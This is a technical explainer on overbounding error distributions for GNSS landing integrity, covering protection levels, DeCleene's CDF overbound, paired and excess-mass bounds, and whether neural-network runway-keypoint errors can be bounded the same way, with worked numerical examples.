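# Overbounding error distributions and whether neural perception errors can be overbounded

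## What must an error bound guarantee during an approach to land?

An overbound is a simple probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, that is used in place of the real distribution of a sensor's errors and is provably at least as pessimistic. Aviation engineers developed the idea around 2000 for satellite navigation. An aircraft that lands by satellite cannot measure its own position error, so its receiver computes a limit that the error should almost never exceed. Overbounds justify trusting that limit. Researchers at Stanford and Airbus now want similar limits for systems that find the runway with a camera and a neural network. The mathematics is much the same, but the errors are of a different kind, and whether they can be overbounded is an open question.

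### One approach

An airliner in cloud, two and a half minutes from the runway, can navigate by GPS with the help of a satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS), such as WAAS in North America or EGNOS in Europe. An SBAS is a network of ground stations that checks the GPS signals and broadcasts corrections, together with figures for how wrong the corrections may be. Under a procedure called LPV, this guidance can take the aircraft down to 250 feet, where the pilot must see the runway or abort the landing. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* gives LPV's alert limits, the largest position errors that the operation can safely tolerate, as 50 m vertically and 40 m horizontally.

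The receiver cannot measure its own position error, so it computes a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only with a stated tiny probability, and compares that with the alert limit. The approach continues if the protection level is below the alert limit. Otherwise, the system counts as unavailable and the crew must rely on something else. The dangerous case is when the protection level is below the alert limit but the true error exceeds that limit, and no warning arrives in time (within six seconds for SBAS). Engineers call this hazardously misleading information, and its probability is the integrity risk.

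Sources differ slightly on what counts as "hazardously misleading information". ESA calls an error that exceeds the protection level "misleading information" and adds "hazardously" only when the error also exceeds the alert limit, whereas a National Academies text on WAAS uses "hazardously misleading information" for any error beyond the protection level. The designer of the ground system has to meet the stricter test. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006) explain in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* that International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules treat any error beyond the protection level as out of tolerance and, for the most demanding approaches, allow a probability of 2×10⁻⁷ per approach.

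A probability of 10⁻⁷ per 150-second approach is too small to verify by observation. According to GPS World, it amounts to one event in 47.5 years of continuous approaches, while a 95% accuracy figure needs only hundreds or thousands of independent samples. The bound must be safe at that probability and still tight enough to use, because a very large protection level would trivially satisfy the integrity requirement but make every approach unavailable.

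### From range errors to a protection level

A receiver measures its distance to each satellite, and after all corrections an error εᵢ remains in the distance to satellite i. The receiver then finds the position and clock offset that best fit all the distances, with weights of 1/σᵢ² so that noisier satellites count for less. Close to the solution this fit is linear. The vertical position error is therefore a weighted sum of the range errors, as Trilles, Maliet and colleagues set out in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*:

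e = Σ sᵢεᵢ

Here sᵢ is the number of metres the height estimate moves when range i is wrong by one metre. The receiver can calculate it from the satellites' positions in the sky and the weights. The receiver does not know the errors εᵢ and has only a σᵢ for each satellite, which it calculates from separate figures for the satellite's clock and orbit, the ionosphere, the lower atmosphere, and the receiver's own noise and signal reflections.

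If the range errors are independent and have mean zero, the variance of e is Σ sᵢ²σᵢ². If they are also Gaussian, then e is Gaussian, and a single multiplier K turns its standard deviation into a limit:

PL = K · √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²)

K depends only on the permitted risk. Roturier and colleagues give the vertical protection level a risk of 10⁻⁷, with a further 10⁻⁷ for failures of the ground system. They count one 150-second approach as one independent sample, because ionospheric errors stay correlated for about 360 seconds. The height can be wrong upwards or downwards, so each tail of the Gaussian gets half the risk. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard Gaussian, the probability that it lies at or below a given value. Then

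2 · [1 − Φ(K)] = 10⁻⁷, which gives K = Φ⁻¹(1 − 5×10⁻⁸) = 5.33.

Reducing the risk a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁹, would raise K only to 6.11. The increase is small because Gaussian tails fall off so fast, and K would have to rise more for a distribution with slower tails.

For example, suppose the receiver sees four satellites, one directly overhead and three at 30° above the horizon, evenly spaced around the compass. With four measurements and four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock), the weights don't affect the solution, and the equations give e = −2ε₁ + ⅔(ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄).

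| Satellite | σᵢ | sᵢ | sᵢ²σᵢ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overhead | 1.0 m | −2 | 4 m² |
| Low, first | 1.5 m | ⅔ | 1 m² |
| Low, second | 1.5 m | ⅔ | 1 m² |
| Low, third | 1.5 m | ⅔ | 1 m² |

The last column adds up to 7 m², so the protection level is 5.33 × √7 = 14.1 m. This is well below the 50 m limit for LPV and also below the 20 m limit that Roturier and colleagues list for a stricter class of approach. For Category I, the most demanding operation in their table, they list a range of 10 to 15 m, and 14.1 m meets only the looser end of it. If a disturbed ionosphere raises σ for the low satellites to 6 m, the protection level rises to 38 m and only LPV remains available, even though the aircraft's actual error may not have changed.

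A more conservative calculation assumes that every range error is at its own limit of 5.33σᵢ and shifts the height in the same direction, which gives a total of nearly 27 m. Walter, Enge and Hansen, who proposed the square-root formula in *A Proposed Integrity Equation for WAAS MOPS*, tested this worst-case sum in simulation. It was safe, but it predicted errors roughly twice as large as the real ones and greatly reduced availability. The square-root formula makes the protection level small enough to be practical, but it depends on assumptions about the errors.

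### Why a measured standard deviation is not enough

The formula's only input is σ, and using the standard deviation of collected range errors for it can understate the risk of large errors. Suppose the overhead satellite's error comes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.95 m 999 times out of 1,000, and from one with a standard deviation of 10 m the remaining time. The overall standard deviation is 1 m, as in the table, but the error exceeds 5.33 m about six times in 10,000, while the rate the formula assumes is once in ten million.

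One could instead check the far tail directly, by confirming that each satellite's error exceeds 5.33σᵢ no more than once in ten million times. Trilles and colleagues call this approach naïve, and an extreme case shows why. Suppose each range error in the table is either +5.3σᵢ or −5.3σᵢ, decided by a separate coin toss. No error exceeds 5.33σᵢ, so every satellite passes the check. The overhead satellite's error moves the height by 10.6 m up or down, and each low satellite's error moves it by 5.3 m. Half the time, at least two of the low satellites move it in the same direction as the overhead one, and the position error is then at least 15.9 m, which exceeds the protection level of 14.1 m.

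Real satellites do not behave like this, but in general several moderate range errors can add up to one large position error, so the middle of the distribution matters as well as the tail. Each σᵢ in the formula must therefore come with a guarantee about the whole distribution, called an overbound, that still holds after the receiver multiplies the errors by sᵢ and adds them together.

Walter and colleagues concluded early on that σ has to be a bounding estimate rather than a best estimate. In one of their simulations, the true size of the errors varied between 50% and 125% of the predicted size, and the protection level failed even though the prediction was too high in most cases. They also tested the formula on 1.18 million real readings from four reference stations, and the vertical error never reached 4.5 times its predicted σ. This is encouraging but weak evidence at the 10⁻⁷ level,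 because if the readings came once a second, the 360-second correlation time leaves only about 3,300 independent ones.

The usual remedy is sigma inflation, which means widening the Gaussian until it covers the tails in the data. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* notes that purely empirical inflation doesn't guarantee that the protection level holds at the required probability. Roturier and colleagues recount that ICAO's panel of experts hoped for a general rule for bounding range errors with Gaussians, found none that would suit every system, and decided in June 2000 to leave the method to each system's designer. The formula is therefore standard, but each designer must justify the σ it uses.

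### Nominal errors and faults

At some other stations in the same trial, Walter and colleagues saw position errors that the formula did not cover. They traced these errors to receivers that had falsely locked on to satellite signals. They treated the errors as faults, which a separate check has to catch, and did not widen σ to cover them.

Satellite integrity treats nominal errors and faults separately. Nominal errors are the everyday ones, and the overbound has to cover them. Faults are departures from that everyday behaviour, and they have their own probability and monitoring. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* reports that, after WAAS corrections, the error from a well-observed satellite's clock and orbit stays within about 0.33 m 95% of the time. The chapter also lists five GPS clock and orbit faults since 2008, including a clock that jumped by 20 m and a wrong orbit broadcast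 that led to errors of over 400 m. A Gaussian that covered 400 m at 5.33σ would need a σ of 75 m, which is too large for any approach to use.

The integrity risk is then the sum, over all nominal and faulty cases, of each case's probability multiplied by the chance that a dangerous error goes unannounced in that case. This total must fit within the budget. If a certain fault occurs on one approach in 10,000 and its share of the budget is 10⁻⁷, the monitor may miss it at most once in 1,000 times. A common monitor is the residual test, which checks whether redundant measurements agree with one another as closely as their error model predicts. The test needs more measurements than unknowns. It could not detect an error with the four satellites in the example, because four ranges always fit four unknowns perfectly, however wrong the ranges are.

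Whether an error is classified as nominal or as a fault is partly a choice. Inside GNSS points out that "nominal" conditions in practice include many near-nominal and off-nominal ones. Counting an awkward error as nominal makes σ larger, while counting it as a fault keeps σ small but requires knowing how often it happens and showing that a monitor will catch it.

### The camera alternative

A camera can supply the same position without satellites. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a neural network locates keypoints, here the runway's four corners, in an image and outputs a σ for each pixel coordinate. The corners' true positions on the ground are known, so a calculation called Perspective-n-Point (PnP) can then find the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation)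 for which the corners would appear closest to where the network put them. PnP gives less weight to corners with a large σ. Four corners yield eight coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves a little redundancy for a residual test. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) adds such uncertainties to an already trained detector. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) also computes a protection level, as satellite navigation does, with Gaussian pixel noise as the nominal error and a misidentified corner as an example of a fault.

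Near the solution, PnP is also approximately linear, so the pose error is a weighted sum of pixel errors and the square-root formula applies almost unchanged. However, σ for a satellite is based on continuous signal measurements from a network of stations at surveyed positions, whereas σ for a keypoint is an output of the same neural network whose error it describes. Valentin and colleagues expect the keypoint σ to match the real errors only on images to which the network generalises well. Bruvik and colleagues assume a fault rate for keypoints because they have no equivalent of the historical monitoring data that supports satellite fault rates. In *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022) add that each point in an image may have its own error distribution, depending on the light around it, and conclude that satellite methods cannot be applied directly to cameras.

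When satellite range errors are modeled as Gaussians with the stated σ, their weighted sum is guaranteed to bound the real position error at a probability of one in ten million. The question is whether the σ of a keypoint can provide the same guarantee.

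## When can one distribution safely stand in for another?

The coin-toss errors in the earlier example passed a check of the far tail but still broke the protection level. They were unrealistic because they were never close to zero, but a milder error causes the same problem. Suppose an error is exactly 0 half the time, and +4.9σ or −4.9σ a quarter of the time each. It never exceeds +5.2σ, while a Gaussian error does so once in ten million times, so it looks safer than the Gaussian in the far tail.

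When four of these errors are added, the Gaussian model gives the total a standard deviation of 2σ, because variances add, and a one-in-ten-million limit of 10.4σ on the positive side. But the actual errors are all +4.9σ with probability (¼)⁴ = 1/256, which makes the total 19.6σ. Three positive errors and a zero total 14.7σ, which is also over the limit. The total therefore exceeds the limit about once in 28 times.

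Rife, Walter and Blanch (2004), in *Overbounding SBAS and GBAS Error Distributions with Excess-Mass Functions*, call this kind of check tail bounding. They note that it still fails in a stricter version that requires the Gaussian's density to be at least as high as the real one at every point beyond the limit. In the example, the problem comes from errors of 4.9σ, just inside the point where the check begins.

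### DeCleene's definition

In 2000 Bruce DeCleene proposed comparing the two distributions everywhere, which Rife and colleagues describe as the first true overbound. Let F be the CDF of the real error and G the CDF of the simpler distribution, both centred on zero. Then G is a CDF overbound of F if

G(x) ≥ F(x) for every x < 0, and

G(x) ≤ F(x) for every x ≥ 0.

For a negative x, the CDF is the probability of an error at least that far to the left. For a positive x, the probability of an error further to the right is one minus the CDF, which is why the inequality turns round. Together the two lines mean that, whatever distance one picks, the overbound has at least as much probability beyond it as the real error has, on each side. In a sketch of the two curves, the overbound (o) is the flatter S, and it crosses the real CDF (r) at zero:

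```
F(x)
0.95 |                                  r         o
0.85 |                              r     o
0.75 |                            r   o
0.65 |                          r  o
0.50 |                        X
0.35 |                   o  r
0.25 |                o   r
0.15 |            o     r
0.05 |    o         r
     +------------------------------------------------
                              x = 0
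```

The definition doesn't involve K or the protection level. Under this definition, a Gaussian with standard deviation σ doesn't overbound the error from the opening example, because that error exceeds 4σ a quarter of the time and the Gaussian does so only about three times in 100,000. To have enough probability beyond every point, the Gaussian would need a standard deviation of 7.3σ.

Rife and colleagues point out that, for two Gaussians centred on zero, the wider one is always a CDF overbound of the narrower one. A larger σ is therefore always safer when a designer is unsure of its value. Some later kinds of overbound lack this property.

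### Why the bound survives addition

DeCleene's theorem applies to weighted sums of independent real errors. If every real error and every overbound has a unimodal distribution that is symmetric about zero, then a weighted sum of the overbounds is a CDF overbound for the same weighted sum of the real errors.

Trilles and colleagues remark that statisticians already knew this mathematics. In 1948 Z. W. Birnbaum had defined what it means for one random variable to be "more peaked" than another. Proschan (1964), in *Peakedness of Distributions of Convex Combinations*, gives the definition for variables centred on zero: X is more peaked than Y if

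P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ P(|Y| ≥ t) for every t ≥ 0.

For symmetric errors, this single inequality is equivalent to DeCleene's pair, because each side of the distribution holds half of the probability. A CDF overbound is then a less peaked distribution, and Birnbaum proved that summing errors preserves this ordering.

The proof replaces the real errors with their overbounds one at a time and shows that no replacement makes a large total less likely. Mattner (2018) gives a short version in *Lower bounds for tails of sums of independent symmetric random variables*, roughly as follows.

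A symmetric unimodal density is shaped like a hill, here with its peak at zero. If the hill is cut into thin horizontal slices, each slice is a uniform distribution centred on zero. Drawing an error from the density is therefore the same as picking a slice at random, with thicker and wider slices more likely, and then picking a point uniformly within it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Unimodal distribution* gives an equivalent description, in which a variable is unimodal with its peak at zero exactly when it is the product of a uniform variable on [0, 1] and another, independent variable.

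Next, take one slice, say a uniform error U between −2 m and +2 m, and add a fixed amount x to it. How likely is the total to land within 1 m of zero? With x = 0, the interval of possible totals is 4 m long and 2 m of it lies in the target, so the probability is ½. With x = 2 m, the totals run from 0 to 4 m and the probability is ¼. With x = 3 m or more it is zero. For any slice and any target centred on zero, moving the slice away from the centre either leaves the overlap as it was or reduces it. Since this is true of every slice, it is true of the whole hill. For a symmetric unimodal error U,

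g(x) = P(|U + x| ≤ t) never increases as |x| grows.

Now let x be random too, first as a real error Y and then as Y's overbound. The overbound is at least as likely as Y to be far from zero, where g is lower, so the average of g falls or stays the same. Replacing Y with its overbound therefore cannot make the total more likely to be within t of zero. This is true for any t, so U plus the overbound is at most as peaked as U plus Y.

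With several errors, U is the sum of all the errors except the one being replaced. The argument works only if this sum is symmetric and unimodal, which a lemma by Wintner guarantees. Two centred uniform errors add up to a distribution shaped like a trapezium or a triangle, with its highest part in the middle, and any mixture of such distributions is also symmetric and unimodal. The replacements can therefore continue until only overbounds are left. The weights sᵢ don't affect the argument, because multiplying an error and its overbound by the same number stretches both distributions equally, and a minus sign doesn't change a symmetric distribution.

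With Gaussian overbounds, the square-root formula for the protection level therefore still holds, but the real errors no longer have to be Gaussian.

The argument also covers slightly more cases than the theorem. The lemma behind the replacement step, which appears in the physics paper *Positive-temperature spin-glass order on the three-dimensional Migdal-Kadanoff lattice* (2026), requires only the errors that stay in place to be symmetric and unimodal. The error being replaced can have any shape. So if just one error is lopsided or has several peaks, it can be replaced first and the others afterward, as long as its overbound is less peaked than it is. Under that condition, the guarantee can fail only if at least two errors are lopsided or have several peaks.

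### What goes wrong without each assumption

Suppose every range error is Gaussian with a mean of +0.5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m. No Gaussian centred on zero is a CDF overbound for it, however wide. At x = 0 the real CDF is below ½ and every zero-mean Gaussian's CDF is exactly ½, but the definition doesn't allow the overbound to be higher there. A zero-mean Gaussian with σ = 1.1 m fails the definition in the middle of the distribution but covers the real tail beyond 5.5 m, which is enough for a single error at K = 5.33. It isn't enough for the sum of four errors. The protection level is then 5.33 × 1.1 × √4 = 11.7 m, but the four means add up to 2 m, so the total exceeds 11.7 m about six times in ten million instead of once.

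When errors are added together, the mean of the sum grows in proportion to the number of errors, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The widening needed therefore depends on how many errors the receiver adds, which the designer may not know. Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, quote a correction from earlier work that would raise σ here to 1.19 m for four errors and 1.38 m for sixteen. They consider it very conservative and say it often makes the protection level too large to use.

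A lopsided error can satisfy both of DeCleene's inequalities, yet the sum of many such errors can exceed its protection level too often. Suppose an error is equally likely to be positive or negative, with the positive half following a Gaussian with σ = 1 m and the negative half a Gaussian with σ = 0.1 m. The distribution has a single peak and a median of zero, and a Gaussian with σ = 1 m is a CDF overbound for it. But its mean is 0.36 m, because the positive errors are larger. Adding four such errors causes almost no problem, because when the total exceeds the protection level of 10.7 m, all four are almost always positive, and the Gaussian model is accurate in that case. With 100 errors, the total has a mean of 36 m and a standard deviation of about 6 m, and it exceeds the protection level of 53 m more than three times in 1,000.

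Maliet and colleagues consider up to 100 independent error sources, because each satellite contributes several. The proof fails for lopsided errors because it uses Wintner's lemma, which requires symmetry. Sato (1993), in *Convolution of Unimodal Distributions Can Produce any Number of Modes*, showed that the sum of two independent errors with the same single-peaked distribution can have any number of peaks, even infinitely many.

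Losing the single peak does much less damage if the distributions are still symmetric. In an example from Mattner, one error is +1 or −1 by coin toss and the other is always zero. Each is overbounded by a coin toss between +1 and −1, which has at least as much probability beyond every point as the error it replaces. The two overbounds cancel half the time, but the real total is always 1 away from zero, so an error that large is twice as likely as the model predicts. The proof fails here because a coin toss has no probability near its centre, so shifting it can bring the total closer to zero.

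Mattner cites a theorem by Pruss (1997) that the real risk for independent symmetric errors is never more than double the risk computed from symmetric overbounds, however many peaks the distributions have. A designer who was sure that the errors were symmetric, but not that their distributions had a single peak, could therefore halve the permitted risk, which raises K by about 2%, from 5.33 to 5.45.

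That remedy requires a CDF overbound, and an error distribution with a gap at its centre has no Gaussian one. If the error is never within 1 cm of zero, its CDF stays at ½ from −1 cm to +1 cm. At half a centimetre, the definition requires the Gaussian's CDF to be no higher than the real one, but it is above ½. Widening the Gaussian lowers its CDF there, but never to ½. Such a gap may be harmless, as when the error is equally likely to be +1 cm or −1 cm. DeCleene's definition is strict even in the middle of the distribution because the proof needs the inequality to hold for every t.

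The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which is a separate condition from the shape of their distributions. If four errors of standard deviation σ are identical, their sum has a standard deviation of 4σ, twice the 2σ that the formula gives.

Inside GNSS doubts that real satellite errors meet any of these conditions. Reflected signals and atmospheric delays can, for physical reasons, have differently shaped distributions on the positive and negative sides. Rare disturbances can add small peaks far from the centre, which are hard to tell from chance in a finite sample. Even the true mean is difficult to measure with enough confidence, so designers usually make σ larger to allow for it. The article concludes that one can assume or assert the theorem's conditions but not demonstrate them. Engineers have since developed bounds that need weaker assumptions about shape, but these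 generally lead to larger protection levels or more complicated calculations.

### From a sample to a protection level

Shively's *A Comparison of LAAS Error Bounding Concepts* examines how to choose σ for the Local Area Augmentation System (LAAS), a landing aid with reference receivers on the ground near the airport. Shively estimated that about 25,000 independent errors could be collected in a year for satellites in one elevation band. Errors from different directions may have different spreads because the signals reflect off different surroundings, so a pooled sample can be a mixture of Gaussians. One of Shively's cases is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5.

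In this example, these values are in metres, and a year's sample matches the mixture as closely as whole numbers allow. The sample's standard deviation is 1.12 m. The table compares the sample with a Gaussian at several distances. For brevity, it counts positive and negative errors together, but a real check would treat each side separately.

| Distance from zero | Errors beyond it, out of 25,000 | Smallest σ that covers them |
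| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | 13,202 | 0.79 m |
| 1 m | 6,881 | 0.92 m |
| 2 m | 2,281 | 1.18 m |
| 3 m | 569 | 1.32 m |
| 4 m | 96 | 1.38 m |
| 5 m | 11 | 1.42 m |
| 6 m | 1 | 1.46 m |

For example, 96 of the 25,000 errors, or 0.38%, are beyond 4 m. A Gaussian error is beyond 2.89 standard deviations that often, so a Gaussian needs a σ of at least 4 ÷ 2.89 = 1.38 m to have as much probability beyond 4 m as the sample. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) describes the tightest Gaussian CDF overbound as the one with the smallest σ that satisfies the inequalities everywhere. Satisfying them at the distances in the table requires a σ of at least 1.46 m.

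But 1.46 m depends on a single error, and the values in the column are still rising where the data end. The LAAS formula needs a bound at 5.81σ, but Shively calculated that a year of data reaches only to about 4σ. Something other than the sample therefore has to justify the shape of the tail. Shively also criticised the common practice of drawing a Gaussian above the largest observed error and calling it an overbound, because this alone gives no level of confidence.

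In this example, the cause of the spread justifies the overbound. If there are only two groups of errors and each is Gaussian and centred on zero, a Gaussian with σ = 1.5 m matches the wider group's distribution and overbounds the narrower one, so it overbounds any mixture of the two. The mixture is also symmetric with a single peak, as the theorem requires. The designer therefore broadcasts 1.5 m, inflating the sample's standard deviation by a factor of 1.34.

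Now suppose that all four satellites in the earlier example have independent errors of this kind. The height error was −2ε₁ + ⅔(ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄), so the variance of its overbound is

(2 × 1.5)² + 3 × (⅔ × 1.5)² = 9 + 3 = 12 m²,

and the protection level is 5.33 × √12 = 18.5 m. This is within the 50 m alert limit for LPV and just within the 20 m limit for the stricter class of approach.

Since the mixture is known here, one can calculate the real risk. The height error exceeds the protection level of 18.5 m with a probability of about 1.3×10⁻⁸, well below the permitted 10⁻⁷. Using the sample's standard deviation of 1.12 m instead of 1.5 m would have lowered the protection level to 13.8 m, but the real error would have exceeded it about 15 times in a million, or 150 times as often as permitted.

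The safe result depends on there being only two groups. Suppose one error in 10,000 came from a third group, with σ = 4 m. A year's sample would contain two or three of these errors, most too small to stand out, and the table would look much the same. But the height error would exceed 18.5 m about two times in a million, roughly 20 times the permitted rate.

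## How are biased, lopsided and two-peaked errors bounded?

DeCleene's theorem requires errors that are symmetric about zero and have a single peak. To cover other errors, Rife, Pullen and colleagues (2006), in *Paired overbounding for nonideal LAAS and WAAS error distributions*, replaced the single overbound with two distributions that enclose the real one. If F is the CDF of the real error, a paired overbound is a left bound with CDF L and a right bound with CDF R such that

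L(x) ≥ F(x) ≥ R(x) for every x.

These two inequalities keep the same direction along the whole axis, whereas DeCleene's change direction at zero. The proof that the bound still holds when errors are added is therefore shorter and needs no assumption about the shape of their distributions.

### Why a pair survives addition

Pick a random number u between 0 and 1, and find the point where each of the three curves reaches the height u. This is a standard way to generate random errors, and the three points follow the distributions L, F and R. L is the highest curve, so it reaches u first, and R reaches it last. On every draw, therefore,

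left value ≤ real error ≤ right value.

We repeat this with a new u for each error. The left values then add up to no more than the real total, and the right values to no less. The right-hand sum is therefore at least as likely as the real total to exceed any given limit, and the left-hand sum is at least as likely to fall below any given limit. Trilles and colleagues reach the same result with integrals, replacing one error at a time with its bound.

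A negative weight sᵢ swaps the left and right bounds. Designers therefore make the two bounds mirror images of each other, so that only the size of sᵢ matters. They usually choose two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σᵢ and with means of −bᵢ and +bᵢ, where bᵢ is called the bias. The right bound on the position error is then a Gaussian with mean Σ|sᵢ|bᵢ, and the protection level is

PL = Σ|sᵢ|bᵢ + K · √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²).

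The four errors in the earlier example are each Gaussian with a mean of +0.5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m. A pair with b = 0.5 m and σ = 1 m encloses them, and the protection level for their sum is 2 + 10.7 = 12.7 m. The real total exceeds this level five times in 100 million, half the permitted rate, because nearly all the risk is on the positive side.

The older correction, which raises σ to 1.19 m, also gives 12.7 m in this case. But the designer has to choose that correction in advance, whereas the paired formula uses the current weights. The correction is still useful where the broadcast message has no room for a bias. In *Paired overbounding and application to GPS augmentation*, Rife, Pullen and colleagues (2004) simulated worst-case geometries at ten locations in the United States and Europe and found that raising σ by 18% was enough to cover biases of up to 10 cm on every satellite.

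### Errors with two peaks

Suppose an error is either +d or −d, with equal probability. A zero-mean Gaussian cannot overbound its CDF because the distribution has a gap at its centre, but the error always lies between constant errors of −d and +d, so a bias of b = d encloses it. If the sensor also adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, two Gaussians with that σ, centred on −d and +d, enclose the total error.

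Let d be 1 m and σ be 0.5 m. The noise partly fills the gap between the peaks, so a zero-mean Gaussian CDF overbound now exists. Its density at zero can't exceed the real density in the dip, so its standard deviation must be at least 3.7 m. For the sum of four such errors, this would give a protection level of 39 m, which DeCleene's theorem wouldn't justify because the errors have two peaks. The paired bound gives 4 + 5.3 = 9.3 m, which the real total exceeds about six times in a billion.

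Reflected satellite signals can cause two-peaked errors. If the reflection makes the error oscillate like a sine wave, the error spends most of its time near the two extremes. The 2004 paper by Rife and colleagues applied the paired bound to a two-peaked model of reflection errors and cut the required inflation factor by more than 40% compared with an earlier analysis.

The drawback is that the biases add up in full. For 100 of the two-peaked errors, the formula gives 100 m for the biases and 27 m for the noise, or 127 m in total. The positive and negative errors mostly offset each other, so a limit of about 59 m would be enough. The formula cannot give this smaller limit because the same pair also encloses an error that is always +1 m plus noise.

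Because of this caution, the limit of 127 m would still hold if all 100 errors had the same sign at the same time, perhaps from a common cause, as long as the noise remained independent. A formula that relied on the signs cancelling would fail in that case.

### The limits of a Gaussian pair

The paired theorem holds for any shape of error, but Gaussian bounds with equal σ fit only a few shapes. The right bound must have more probability than the real error far to the right and less far to the left. The left bound must do the opposite. The real CDF must therefore lie between two copies of the same Gaussian CDF, one shifted left by b and the other right by b.

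This rules out tails lighter than the Gaussian's as well as heavier ones. Suppose the real error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the designer cautiously chooses a pair with σ = 1.8 m. The real error falls below −5.33 m once in 20 million times, while a zero-mean Gaussian with σ = 1.8 m falls below −9.6 m that often. The pair therefore needs a bias of at least 4.3 m to enclose the real error at this probability, and the required bias grows without limit farther into the tail.

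A larger σ is therefore not automatically safer for a Gaussian pair, although it was for DeCleene's overbound. The 2004 paper by Rife and colleagues on excess mass gives a safe method for cases where the designer knows a range for the real σ. The designer chooses the bias so that a pair with the real σ would enclose the error, then uses the largest σ in that range to compute the protection level. The result is safe because it is at least as large as the protection level for the real σ.

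Other errors cannot be bounded by any pair of Gaussians. Without noise, the two-peaked error is never below −d, but the right-hand Gaussian always has some probability below −d. Any finite sample has the same problem because it contains nothing beyond its largest errors. The lopsided error from earlier, with σ = 1 m on the positive side and 0.1 m on the negative side, has no Gaussian pair because its right bound would need a σ of at least 1 m to cover the positive tail and at most 0.1 m to stay below the negative tail.

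Designers can require the inequalities to hold only over the range of the data, but the bias may still be very large. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* uses a sample in which 90% of errors came from a Gaussian with σ = 1 m and the rest from one with σ = 10 m, centred at +1 m. The sample's bias was only 0.02 m, but the best Gaussian pair had a bias of 10.55 m and a σ of 6.75 m.

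### Excess mass

The protection level uses only the right tail of the right bound and the left tail of the left bound. The trouble comes from the opposite tails, which the calculation never uses. Rife and colleagues removed most of the constraint on them by letting each bound have a total probability of slightly more than one, 1 + ε. The conditions become

1 − F(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · [1 − R(x)] and F(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · L(x).

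With ε = 0.0025, the right side of the first condition exceeds 1 at any point more than 2.8σ to the left of the right bound's centre. The condition always holds there, because no probability can be greater than 1. Errors with hard limits or light tails can now be bounded by a pair of Gaussians. Each bound must still cover the whole tail of the actual error distribution on its own side, so that tail can be no heavier than a Gaussian's.

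The bound still holds when errors are added, because the proof with integrals needs only non-negative densities. However, the total masses multiply, so the bound on the sum of n errors has total mass (1 + ε)ⁿ. The receiver must therefore divide the permitted risk by (1 + ε)ⁿ when it calculates K. For ε = 0.0025 and 100 errors, this raises K only from 5.33 to 5.37.

With this ε, the lopsided error has a pair with σ = 1 m and b = 2.4 m. That bias is nearly seven times the error's mean of 0.36 m. If ε is raised to 0.69, a single Gaussian with σ = 1 m and no bias satisfies both conditions. The protection level for four errors is then 11.4 m, compared with 20.4 m for the pair. For 100 errors, K rises to 11.5 and the protection level is 115 m, compared with 297 m for the pair.

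Rife and colleagues concluded that excess mass performed best overall among the methods they compared, provided the broadcast had room for the extra parameter. Maliet and colleagues note, however, that ε must be small enough to have a negligible effect on K if the receiver's formula doesn't account for ε. In *Conservative Sensor Error Modeling Using a Modified Paired Overbound Method* (2019), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also tried to make paired bounds less conservative by dropping the requirement that each bound be a true probability distribution.

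### The two-step method

*Gaussian Bounds of Sample Distributions for Integrity Analysis* (Blanch, Walter and Enge, 2019) combines the paired bound with DeCleene's overbound. The method first encloses the real error between two distributions that are symmetric and single-peaked but need not be Gaussian, then covers each with a Gaussian that has the same centre. Each Gaussian has to satisfy DeCleene's condition on only one side.

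The original method built the intermediate distribution by trial and adjustment and gave the designer no control over its centre. Blanch, Liu and Walter, in *Gaussian Bounding Improvements and an Analysis of the Bias-Sigma Tradeoff*, turned this step into a standard optimisation problem. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a bias b and a small excess mass ε.
2. Represent the real CDF by its values at a series of points.
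3. Search for a right bound that is symmetric about b, has its only peak there, and satisfies the excess-mass condition at every point. All these requirements are linear, so a linear program can find the bound that lies closest to the real distribution, with extra weight on the tail.
4. If no such bound exists, increase b and try again.
5. Find the smallest σ for which a Gaussian centred on b has at least as much probability as this bound beyond every point to the right of b.
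6. Reflect the data about zero and repeat the procedure for the left bound.

The designer then keeps the larger of the two biases and the larger of the two σ values. The receiver uses them in the paired formula and does not need the intermediate distributions.

Two earlier proofs justify the result. The intermediate bounds enclose the real errors, so their sum encloses the real total, whatever its shape. The bounds are also symmetric and single-peaked, so Gaussians can replace them in the sum by DeCleene's theorem. For the lopsided error with ε = 0.0025, the two-step method reduces the bias from 2.4 m to 1.2 m and leaves σ at 1 m.

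A designer can usually lower σ by accepting a larger b. To compare the options, suppose every error has the same b and σ. The protection level is then proportional to

γb + Kσ, where γ = Σ|sᵢ| / √(Σ sᵢ²).

The number γ depends on the satellite geometry and lies between 1 and √n. Blanch and colleagues applied the method to 12 years of clock and orbit errors for six GPS satellites, seen from 200 places on Earth. Each extra unit of the bias b lowered the required σ by about a quarter of a unit. Increasing b therefore helps only if γ is less than K/4, which is about 1.3 for K = 5.33. For typical users γ was well above 2, so the smallest feasible bias was generally best.

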